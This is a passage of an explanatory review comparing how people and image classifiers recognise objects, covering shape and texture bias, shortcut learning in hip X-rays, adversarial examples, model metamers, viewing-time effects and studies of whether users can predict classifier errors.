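If an error remains at the everyday level, the machine may have used a different cue from the one people use. An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer does not reveal which cue the observer used. Geirhos and colleagues separated these cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They used style transfer, in which a program redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An observer who answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one who answers "elephant" has followed the texture.

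The test set has 1,280 such images from sixteen categories. As Kim and colleagues describe it, 160 pictures supplied the shapes and 48 the textures, and the makers used only a selection of the 7,680 possible pairs. The result is a single score, shape bias:

$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. Some studies pool all the images, while others, such as *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), work out a score for each category and report the median, so published figures are not always comparable.

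In 2019, people followed the shape in about 96% of these decisions, and a standard ResNet-50 did so in about 22%. This difference seemed to explain many strange machine errors, so researchers tried to fix them by training on restyled images. The test is still the usual one, but the evidence against it has grown, and that evidence concerns the human figure as much as the machine one.

People in the original experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the sixteen categories. Burgert and colleagues point out that this may have steered them towards shape, particularly when they were unsure. Many of the textures were also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify the shape in some of the images and the texture in others. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Someone who cannot recognise a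 clock's texture has little choice but to answer by shape, so the 96% is probably too high as a measure of people's preference for shape.

For the networks, the test may instead have favored texture. Style transfer applies texture to the whole picture, including the background, so the texture covers far more of the image than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested this by masking the texture outside the object's silhouette. If the score measured how well a network represents shape, masking should have made little difference. But it raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on restyled images had raised that of other networks on the standard test. Much of that training's effect may therefore come from teaching networks to ignore a patterned background.

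The scoring is also a problem, because shape bias doesn't show how much a network recognises. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right, though the first can hardly recognise anything. Convolutional networks are much closer to the first in how much they recognise. Kim and colleagues report that the networks identified, on average, the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% when all 1,000 labels counted, and 20% and 30% when only preselected labels did. Texture's share of the recognised cues, calculated from these averages, is 84% with all labels and 60% with preselected ones, for the same networks and images.

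### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs, weakened one kind of information in each, and measured how much accuracy was left, which avoided any conflict between shape and texture. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose from written category names instead of icons.

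The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| | Large pieces shuffled | Small pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

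The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the small pieces, even though each piece still has its texture, which suggests that it did not work by texture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts, and that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture. The table supports this, but it also partly supports the 2019 finding. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic network lost 20%, so the network depended on texture more than people do.

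The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so the difference between them comes from training. Modern training didn't necessarily give the network a more human way of seeing. Some modern methods blank out or rearrange parts of the training images, which resembles the shuffling in the test, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped. They also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled with great confidence, so the results describe the cues behind easy successes. The cues behind errors on difficult photographs could be different.

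In the same experiment on other kinds of images, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Fields and residential areas are largely defined by their texture, so a bias towards texture may be what that task requires. The test needs only standard image filters and correct labels, so anyone with a classifier for such images can run it on their own collection.

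Kim and colleagues tested each cue by itself. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 images of each. Their score depends on where the correct label comes in the network's full ranking, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. Averaging the scores separately over shape and texture images measures how well the network can use each cue and which it favours. Their baseline ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict test but 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new one.

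That figure depends on the choice of categories, because the shapes and textures come from different objects. An easier set of textures would have raised it. Kim and colleagues also validated their test partly by checking that its results matched their expectations for various training methods, which is weak support if those expectations are wrong. But the two new tests share few methods, and on both the basic ResNet-50 appears much less reliant on texture than it did on the old test.

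### Shape bias in models of 2025 and 2026

Models that learn from images and text together generally use cues more like people do. In the table above, CLIP's profile is almost the same as the human one. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, a family of networks from Meta that learns from images without labels. All six preferred shape on Kim and colleagues' test, but the cue-conflict test found no consistent preference among the OpenCLIP models. In a small experiment in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which used a reduced version of ImageNet with conflicting cues, standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from text descriptions shifted markedly towards shape.

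According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), a chat model that accepts pictures does not simply inherit the bias of its image component, and the wording of the prompt can push some models towards shape or texture even after training. A shape-bias figure for such a model therefore applies to a particular prompt. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* found that models which also learn to generate images lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks, but that the balance varied a good deal between categories of object.

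The silhouettes that Athreya and Malladi used are indirect evidence about the commercial models of 2026. A black silhouette has no surface texture, so the models that named more silhouettes correctly than people did must be able to use an outline. But this doesn't show whether they would follow outline or texture in a photograph that contains both.

A network with a high shape-bias score may also use shape differently from people. Someone who recognises an elephant by its trunk uses only part of its shape. Visual anagrams test whether a network uses the whole shape. The same sixteen square patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so only the arrangement distinguishes them. Some models with nearly human shape bias have shown low to modest sensitivity to arrangement. Such a classifier could do well on the cue-conflict test and still mislabel an object whose parts look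 right but are in the wrong places.

### Texture in the human visual system

Brain research complicates the contrast between people who see shape and machines that see texture. Some regions of the human visual cortex respond selectively to categories such as faces, and neuroscientists commonly assume that these regions underlie object recognition. Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared these regions' responses to photographs and to scrambled images with similar features in the wrong places. The responses distinguished categories but did not distinguish the photographs from the scrambled versions, although people notice such scrambling easily. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to the scrambling.

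*Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (Loke, Soerensen and colleagues, 2024) draws a related conclusion from brain recordings. The researchers used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 57 people as they watched a rapid series of photographs, texture-only versions, and versions with the background removed. They then used the internal responses of five networks to predict the recordings. When people viewed the original photographs, the networks' responses to the texture-only versions predicted the recordings almost as well as their responses to the photographs did. The predictions were best when both the people and the networks were shown textures.

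*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) concludes that the match between networks and brain activity comes from texture, not from overall form. This fits what Loke and colleagues found with scalp recordings. The paper also notes that making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably make them better at predicting neural responses. It therefore questions whether a network's success at predicting brain activity is a sign that it recognises objects as the brain does, as researchers often assume.

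One reason for caution is that Loke and colleagues produced their textures with VGG-19, a close relative of one of the five networks they tested, so the images may have preserved exactly the features that such networks respond to. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these networks' representations of textures do not closely match how people perceive them, so networks and brains could both have texture-like representations without having the same ones.

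People still name objects correctly from their shape, however these regions represent them. A classifier that predicts brain activity well may still make errors that no person would make, so its score on a ranking like Brain-Score cannot replace comparing its answers with people's when trying to explain its errors.

### Shortcuts

Besides an object's shape and texture, a classifier can learn from cues unrelated to the object, as long as they correlate with the label in the training data. Such cues are called shortcuts. Some of the clearest examples come from medicine, because hospitals do not X-ray patients at random.

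For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays, some to detect fractures and others to predict facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures from the image alone. The networks identified the scanner model perfectly and predicted with some accuracy whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Patients with a suspected fracture are more likely to be urgent cases and to be scanned on particular machines, so a network can detect fractures fairly well by recognising the circumstances of the X-ray.

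Badgeley and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture than to one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1. On ordinary test images the AUC was 0.78. To remove the shortcut, they then chose test images in which the patients with and without fractures were alike in age, sex and similar traits, and the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the other hospital variables, it fell to 0.52, which was not detectably better than chance.

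Matching is necessary for a cue like the scanner, which leaves traces across the entire image. If the cue sits in one place, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, it is simpler to cover it and run the classifier again. But covering any part of an image makes the image unusual, which can itself change the answer. Covering an equally large area elsewhere provides a comparison. With matched images, the remaining fractures may be harder to see, which a radiologist can check by reading both sets.

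A shortcut can go unnoticed because it helps on the hospital's own data. It becomes a problem when the classifier moves to a hospital with different scanners, or when a doctor combines its answer with her own knowledge. If she already knows that the case is urgent, and the classifier's answer reflects the same fact, she counts that fact twice.

### Imperceptible changes and unrecognisable equivalents

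Some errors have no cause that a person could see in the picture. An adversarial perturbation is a very small change to an image, chosen so that the classifier's answer changes while people notice little or nothing. The calculation resembles training in reverse, because it leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the error:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

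Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its correct label, $f$ is the classifier and $L$ is the classifier's error. The change to the pixels, $\delta$, cannot exceed a small limit, $\varepsilon$.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such failures are not defects that better engineering would remove. They took small photographs in ten categories, perturbed each one until a network assigned it to a different category chosen at random, and changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled throughout, with dogs under "cat" and ships under "frog". They then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on normal photographs with normal labels. It got 63% right, where guessing would give 10%.

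The new network could only have learned this from the perturbations, because what people see in the images was unrelated to the labels. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to tell the categories apart in ordinary photographs. On this account, a network is vulnerable because it was trained for accuracy and learned predictive patterns that people do not use. The argument doesn't cover every case, since Preetum Nakkiran showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that one can also construct perturbations that fool a particular network but teach a new one nothing. People are also sensitive to some perturbations. *MAME*, a study of how models and people perceive images, cites evidence that changes aimed at a network's higher layers can alter the category that people see.

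Perturbations show what a classifier is too sensitive to, while metamers show which differences it does not respond to. In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same, such as pure yellow light and some mixtures of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded the responses of one layer of a network to a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same responses at that layer and the network gave it the same label as the image.

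If the network discarded the same information as people do, its metamers should look like the original object. Metamers for the early layers mostly did, but those for the late layers were largely unrecognisable, and many looked like noise. The same happened with networks that recognise speech. Training the networks to withstand adversarial perturbations made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than the originals.

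Other networks usually failed to recognise these images too. Each network is therefore insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks, and the task of naming objects cannot require this insensitivity. Although the high kappas between networks show that they tend to fail on the same photographs, they can still differ in what they discard. Perturbations and metamers do not turn up in a normal stream of photographs, so they are little help in estimating how often a classifier will fail in use. They do show that a correct label can rest on something quite unlike what a person sees.

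### Processing time

A typical classifier spends the same amount of computation on every picture, while people look longer at a difficult one. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, examined how much this matters. They rendered 51 three-dimensional models of everyday objects without a background, some upright and some turned into odd positions. For each image, 24 people chose between the correct name and one wrong one. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise that interrupts further visual processing. They then repeated the test without a time limit.

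| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

When people could look for as long as they wanted, about two seconds on average, they recognised turned objects as well as upright ones. At 40 milliseconds, they did only as well as the image-only networks. The test without a time limit was also easier because the two names were on the screen from the start instead of appearing after the picture. But the 40 and 150 millisecond tests differed only in time, and accuracy on unusual poses was almost 19 points higher at 150 milliseconds.

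Hurried people did not fail on the same pictures as the networks, so lack of time cannot be the entire difference. The networks' errors agreed with one another significantly more than with those of people at 40 milliseconds, and since the two groups were about equally accurate, the cap on kappa cannot explain this. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's thin legs, while three of the four people who saw it briefly got it right. The networks correctly identified a jellyfish that could have been a lampshade, but most people did not. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that hurried people rely on overall structure and networks on details, but say a proper test would have to vary the objects' texture separately.

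The choice of pictures weakens the comparison somewhat. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to help choose the poses, and it had failed on nearly half of the unusual ones. The other networks averaged 80% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54% on the rest, while people did about equally well on both. This selection makes networks look more alike than they would on random poses. It does not explain the gap in accuracy between people and networks, because even on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, people without a time limit were nearly perfect and the best image-only network reached only 82%. The kappas are also rather uncertain, because there were only 96 unusual poses.

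The image-only networks were SWAG, BEiT, ConvNeXt, Swin and a standard vision transformer. Besides the three chat models in the table, the study included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 with vision, Claude 3 Opus and SigLIP. The chat models in this study are several generations older than those that Athreya and Malladi tested on silhouettes, so we can't assume that current systems would have the same accuracies. Gemini already matched people in this study. It may have compared both names with the picture, as people can, or its training may have included more rotated objects. The three-dimensional models of the objects were available online, so its training data may even have included them.

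### Making the comparison fair

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they actually do under particular conditions. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, people and machines may give different answers only because they worked under different limits, and they may score equally because a limit held one of them back. Researchers should check three conditions before attributing an error to how a machine processes images.

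| Condition | How it can create a difference | How it can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | The machine must name a breed, while people may say "dog" | With only two names to choose from, either side can reach the right one by elimination |
| Viewing time | People take two seconds over a picture that the network processes in a single pass | A flash of 40 ms brings people down to the networks' accuracy |
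| Image quality | The machine responds to changes too fine for the human eye | A small, blurred copy deprives people of details they would normally use |

People and machines should choose from the same list of answers, given in words rather than icons, and the scoring should treat refusals and answers off the list the same way for both. In the study by Ollikka and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on the unusual poses, below the 50% expected from guessing. This was possible because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong. When the researchers reworded the question for the harder poses, GPT-4o rose from 76% to 78% and Gemini fell from 95% to 91%. It is sensible to try two or three wordings before drawing strong conclusions from a difference of that size.

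No single viewing time is correct, so the most informative comparison includes both a short exposure and unhurried viewing. To match image quality, people should see the image as the network receives it, after any cropping and shrinking. For many networks, that image is only 224 by 224 pixels.

A fair comparison in this sense may be very different from normal working conditions. An archivist works from the full scan, while the classifier gets a reduced copy. Testing both on the reduced copy shows whether the missing detail explains the classifier's errors. If it does, a network that accepts larger images may be all the archive needs. But to find out which pages only the classifier will mislabel in practice, the archive has to test the archivist on the full scan and the classifier on the reduced copy.

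## Finding out which errors users expect

Once an archive has identified the pages that only its classifier mislabels, it can use a prediction task to find out whether its archivists expect those errors. An archivist looks at a page image and predicts the classifier's label, and the archive compares that prediction with the label the classifier gives. Asking archivists how much they trust the classifier wouldn't answer this question, because someone can trust a machine a good deal and still know where it fails.

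### Scoring a user's predictions

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the user correctly predicts the machine's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Sensitivity is fidelity on the cases the machine gets right, and specificity is fidelity on the cases it gets wrong. If $a$ is the machine's accuracy, then

$$\text{fidelity} = a \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-a) \times \text{specificity}$$

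A user might label every picture correctly and always predict that the machine will give the same answer. She would anticipate all of the machine's correct answers and none of its errors, so her sensitivity would be 100%, her specificity would be 0% and her fidelity would equal the machine's accuracy. If the classifier were right 95% of the time, her fidelity would be 95% even though she knew nothing about it. If the developer improved the classifier, her fidelity would rise without her learning anything.

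The table compares her with two other users, who predict only whether the machine will be right.

| User | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity, machine 95% accurate | Fidelity, machine 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts her own, correct answer | 100% | 0% | 95% | 70% |
| Recognises four in five successes and four in five errors | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always expects an error | 0% | 100% | 5% | 30% |

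Only the user in the middle row can tell errors from successes, but with the better machine her fidelity is 15 points lower than that of the user who projects. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the machine's accuracy is reported with it. A quick check is to add sensitivity and specificity and subtract 100%. This gives 60% for the user in the middle row and zero for the other two.

The scores are harder to interpret when users make mistakes themselves. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the machine got 200 wrong, and the person got 100 of those wrong too. With only two labels, their wrong answers must match, so by predicting that the machine would give her own answer, she would anticipate 100 of its 200 errors, a specificity of 50%. These predictions don't help her, because she believes that both she and the machine are right on those images. It is better to record the user's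 own label for every image and calculate specificity only on the images she labels correctly, where a user who projects will always score zero.

The wording of the question also matters. A user may expect an error without knowing which wrong label the machine will choose, so "Will the machine be right?" is easier to answer than "Which label will the machine choose?" The first question is usually enough for someone who only has to decide when to check the machine's work.

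### Evidence that people project their own judgement

Bos and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict an image classifier's results. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) reports that the participants did not improve over several trials and tended to assume that the classifier saw images the way they did. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites the same experiment as evidence that people often can predict a classifier's errors. The 2022 summary is probably more reliable, since two of the researchers on the 2019 experiment also worked on that paper.

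In their own experiment, Glasgow and colleagues asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as being about baseball. Most of the pictures that weren't about baseball showed other sports. Participants saw three blocks of twenty pictures. For each picture, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label, and then learned its answer. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block. The control group, who saw the pictures without further help, predicted 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 answers correctly in the three blocks. They would have scored 14 in each block by assuming the classifier was always right.

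These people labelled about 98% of the pictures correctly, so if they had always predicted their own answer, they would have averaged about 13.8 rather than 12.0. They must sometimes have expected the classifier to disagree with them, and more often than not they chose the wrong pictures. Someone who expected errors on five pictures picked at random would also average 12.0. A few of the better performers did find a pattern. One decided that the field and the uniforms counted for more than bats and gloves. The test was also harder than normal use would be, because the researchers had picked pictures on which the classifier did much worse than its usual accuracy of over 90%.

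In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) report from their earlier work that people tend to assume an AI system makes decisions the way people do. Yang and colleagues (2021), in a study of explanations, call this belief projection.

The most detailed measurements come from school mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect a machine to do worse on the problems that people find hard. This differs slightly from belief projection, because someone can know the answer to a hard problem and still predict that the machine will get it wrong.

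The two economists gave 414 multiple-choice problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%. A problem's difficulty for people had no detectable relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. Other participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a given problem. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell as problems got harder for people, about half as steeply as their estimates for a person, so they allowed for some difference between ChatGPT and people but not nearly enough.

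Participants also saw the result on one problem and then revised their estimate for another. They lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one, and raised it more after a success on a hard problem. This reasoning is sound for people. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, a failure on an easy problem lowers the chance that the student is strong from 50% to 9%, while a failure on a hard one lowers it only to 33%. But if a machine's failures are unrelated to how difficult humans find a problem, a failure on an easy problem should lower the estimate no more than a failure on a hard one.

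In a further experiment on the consequences, participants delegated 60 problems one at a time to a person or an AI system, and saw whether each choice succeeded. People were right 78% of the time on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. At the end, participants chose whom to use for ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described as an active agent, 34% of participants chose it for all the problems, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box".

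Each group had only about 60 people, and Dreyfuss and Raux had set the success rates to make overuse of the AI as likely as possible. Overuse also lowered the expected score only slightly, since using the AI for everything would give an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best plan. But the result suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages projection, and a designer can change the presentation without changing the classifier.

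ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so the pattern of its successes is weak evidence about current models. Dreyfuss and Raux present it as an example of the mismatch, not as a measurement of the best models of the time. The model's age does not affect their evidence about people's expectations in the same way, though those expectations may also have changed.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports the idea that people judge machines by a general level of ability. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

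Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how far people generalise from a single answer. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from mathematics to law. In each, a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

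Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to imitate these revisions and compared the imitated expectations with the real answers of eight models. Their score is

$$\frac{\sum \big[\,y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)\,\big]}{\sum \big[\,y + \alpha\,(1-y)\,\big]}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, $b$ is the expected chance of a correct answer, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the model's errors. When $\alpha$ is 1, the score is a graded version of fidelity. When $\alpha$ is 99, as for a user who relies on the model only if at least 99% sure of it, the score is close to a graded specificity.

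GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at equal weights, 0.569, and the worst at the high weight, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for ranking the models is weak. At the high weight, all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the estimates used only 500 sampled pairs of questions and no direct human predictions about any of the models. A safer conclusion is that people's expectations were a poor guide to the errors of all eight. On questions the models got wrong, the average expected chance of a correct answer was a little over 60%. GPT-4's lead at equal weights probably comes partly from its higher accuracy, for the same reason that the projecting user scores well with a good classifier.

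### Evidence that people can anticipate errors

Other experiments suggest that untrained people know a good deal about how image classifiers fail. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, used ordinary, unaltered photographs that fool many classifiers. A classifier might mistake a bird casting a shadow for a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella for a broom.

In the first of five experiments, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they predicted what the wrong answer would be, so they were not just picking out unusual pictures. In the fifth, they saw photographs one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to how an operator would see them, and could still anticipate the errors. They could not have done this by assuming that the machine would always give the same answer they would.

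Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had earlier tested people on images designed to fool a classifier. Their eight experiments used five sets of images, including meaningless patterns, altered handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects with misleading surface textures. They told most participants that a machine had labelled these images in surprising ways, and asked them to work out the labels.

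People viewed 48 patterns that the network AlexNet had labelled as objects such as bagels and pinwheels. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version, the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, and people still favoured its first choice for 71% of the patterns. When all 48 labels were on the screen, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10% by chance.

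Most of the other results give the share of people or images that beat chance, which can make a modest ability look impressive. In an experiment with eight images resembling television static, every image beat chance, but this required only that more than one in eight participants match it correctly. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could decipher perturbations spread thinly over the whole image, which are often too faint to see.

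In one experiment, people's own answers predicted the network's about as well as deliberate attempts to think like a machine, which complicates the contrast between projecting and predicting. Zhou and Firestone asked a separate group what they themselves would call the 48 patterns, without mentioning a machine's answers. This group agreed with AlexNet at above-chance rates on 81% of the patterns, compared with 79% for the group trying to think like a machine.

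The altered digits differed in that participants could see the real digit but were not allowed to choose it. They still identified the machine's wrong answer more often than chance for 73% of the digits. *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), a reanalysis on a researcher's blog, argues that people who know an error has occurred look for whatever could have caused it. They can do this without seeing the image as the machine does, so their success is not evidence that people and machines see alike.

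### Why the findings differ

The choice of images probably explains much of the disagreement. Nartker and colleagues used photographs that many classifiers misclassify, and the reason for the error is visible in their examples, such as a shadow shaped like part of a sundial. Users can see no such reason when an error is peculiar to one classifier or comes from a shortcut, such as relying on which scanner took an X-ray. Glasgow and colleagues' pictures came from a single classifier, and many of them were, to that classifier, similar to pictures from the wrong category.

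Zhou and Firestone's participants also knew that the machine had given an odd answer to every image and only had to work out which. In practice, the harder part is often suspecting an error at all. The first experiment by Nartker and colleagues did test this, but a test with many errors is still easier than real use. Suppose a user recognises 80% of errors and 80% of successes. If the classifier gets half the test images wrong, 80% of the answers she flags will be errors. If it is 95% accurate, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 images. She would flag 40 of them but also 190 correct answers, so only 17% of the answers she flags would be errors.

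Forced choice also helps. Choosing "broom" over another wrong label for a straw umbrella is much easier than coming up with "broom" unprompted. Zhou and Firestone accept that people could hardly have named the machine's answers without some idea of the options. But Glasgow and colleagues' participants also had just two options and did poorly, so forced choice cannot be the entire explanation.

None of these experiments varied all three conditions together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Users probably anticipate errors with a visible cause, at least when they have a reason to look for one, and fail to anticipate most others.

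An organisation can learn more about its own users by testing them on images from their normal work. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors in 1,000 images, and a specificity of 50% measured on 50 errors has a margin of about 14 points either way, so the organisation will usually have to add images that the machine got wrong. The formula for fidelity can then combine the two scores using the classifier's everyday accuracy. Users should not learn the machine's answers during the test, or the added errors will teach them to expect too many. It may also help to collect users' own labels in a separate session, because labelling an image just before predicting the machine's answer, as Glasgow and colleagues' participants did, could encourage them to repeat their own label.

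### Whether surprising errors put users off

If people judge machines as they judge other people, a mistake that no person would make should damage their confidence more than an understandable one. Dreyfuss and Raux found this effect with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, a reasonable but useless answer might explain where to install the seat, while an unreasonable one might recommend baby food.

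Other parents had rated the two types of answer as equally useless, but the unreasonable ones reduced trust 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the participants who had seen unreasonable answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use Dewey.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but did not find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool make ten diagrams from written instructions, which is a generation task rather than a classification task. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each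 success. The bidding procedure gave them an incentive to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors fell on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they fell on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. After rounding, the estimated difference was one cent with a standard error of one cent, so difficulty could still have an effect about as large as that of two additional errors.

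Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' answers to survey questions about how useful AI is to them. These errors also lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI when the tool had made five errors, though this result came from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see the pattern clearly, as they accept that a calculator can multiply but not talk. In their experiment, both patterns depended on the complexity of the diagram and were about equally easy to notice. Parents may have found it harder to see a pattern in Dewey's unreasonable answers.

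Neither experiment involved a classifier. Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that comes closer. In it, Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed on items described as easy than when it failed on items described as difficult or impossible. That result is about how accurate the model seemed, and the diagram experiment suggests that people's opinion of a tool can fall without a detectable change in what they will pay to use it.

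## Explaining the machine's decisions to its users

People who assume a classifier responds to the same things they do might predict its errors better if they could see what it actually responded to. Developers usually try to show this in one of two ways. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. An explanation by examples shows other pictures alongside the original, such as training images the classifier treats as similar. Researchers test whether either helps by comparing users' scores on the prediction task with and without the explanation.

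### Making a saliency map

One way to make a saliency map is to hide parts of a picture at random and record how the classifier's score changes. Yang, Vong and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Their program first generates 1,000 masks, each of which gives every pixel a number between 0, which blacks the pixel out, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. Neighbouring pixels get similar numbers, so each mask hides patches rather than scattered dots.

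The program applies each mask to the picture, runs the network on the 1,000 results and records the share that the network gives to the label in question. It then averages the masks, counting each one in proportion to that share:

$$\text{map} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is a mask, $g_i$ is the label's share when that mask covers the picture, and $N$ is 1,000.

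Suppose a picture has a flagpole on the left and a barn on the right, the label is "flagpole", and there are only four masks. The label's share is 0.6 with only the left half visible, 0.1 with only the right half, 0.5 with both and 0 with neither, for a total of 1.2. The masks that show the left half account for 1.1 of this, so the left half gets a value of 1.1 / 1.2, or 0.92. The right half gets 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5, which is the value of a region that makes no difference on average, since half of the masks show it.

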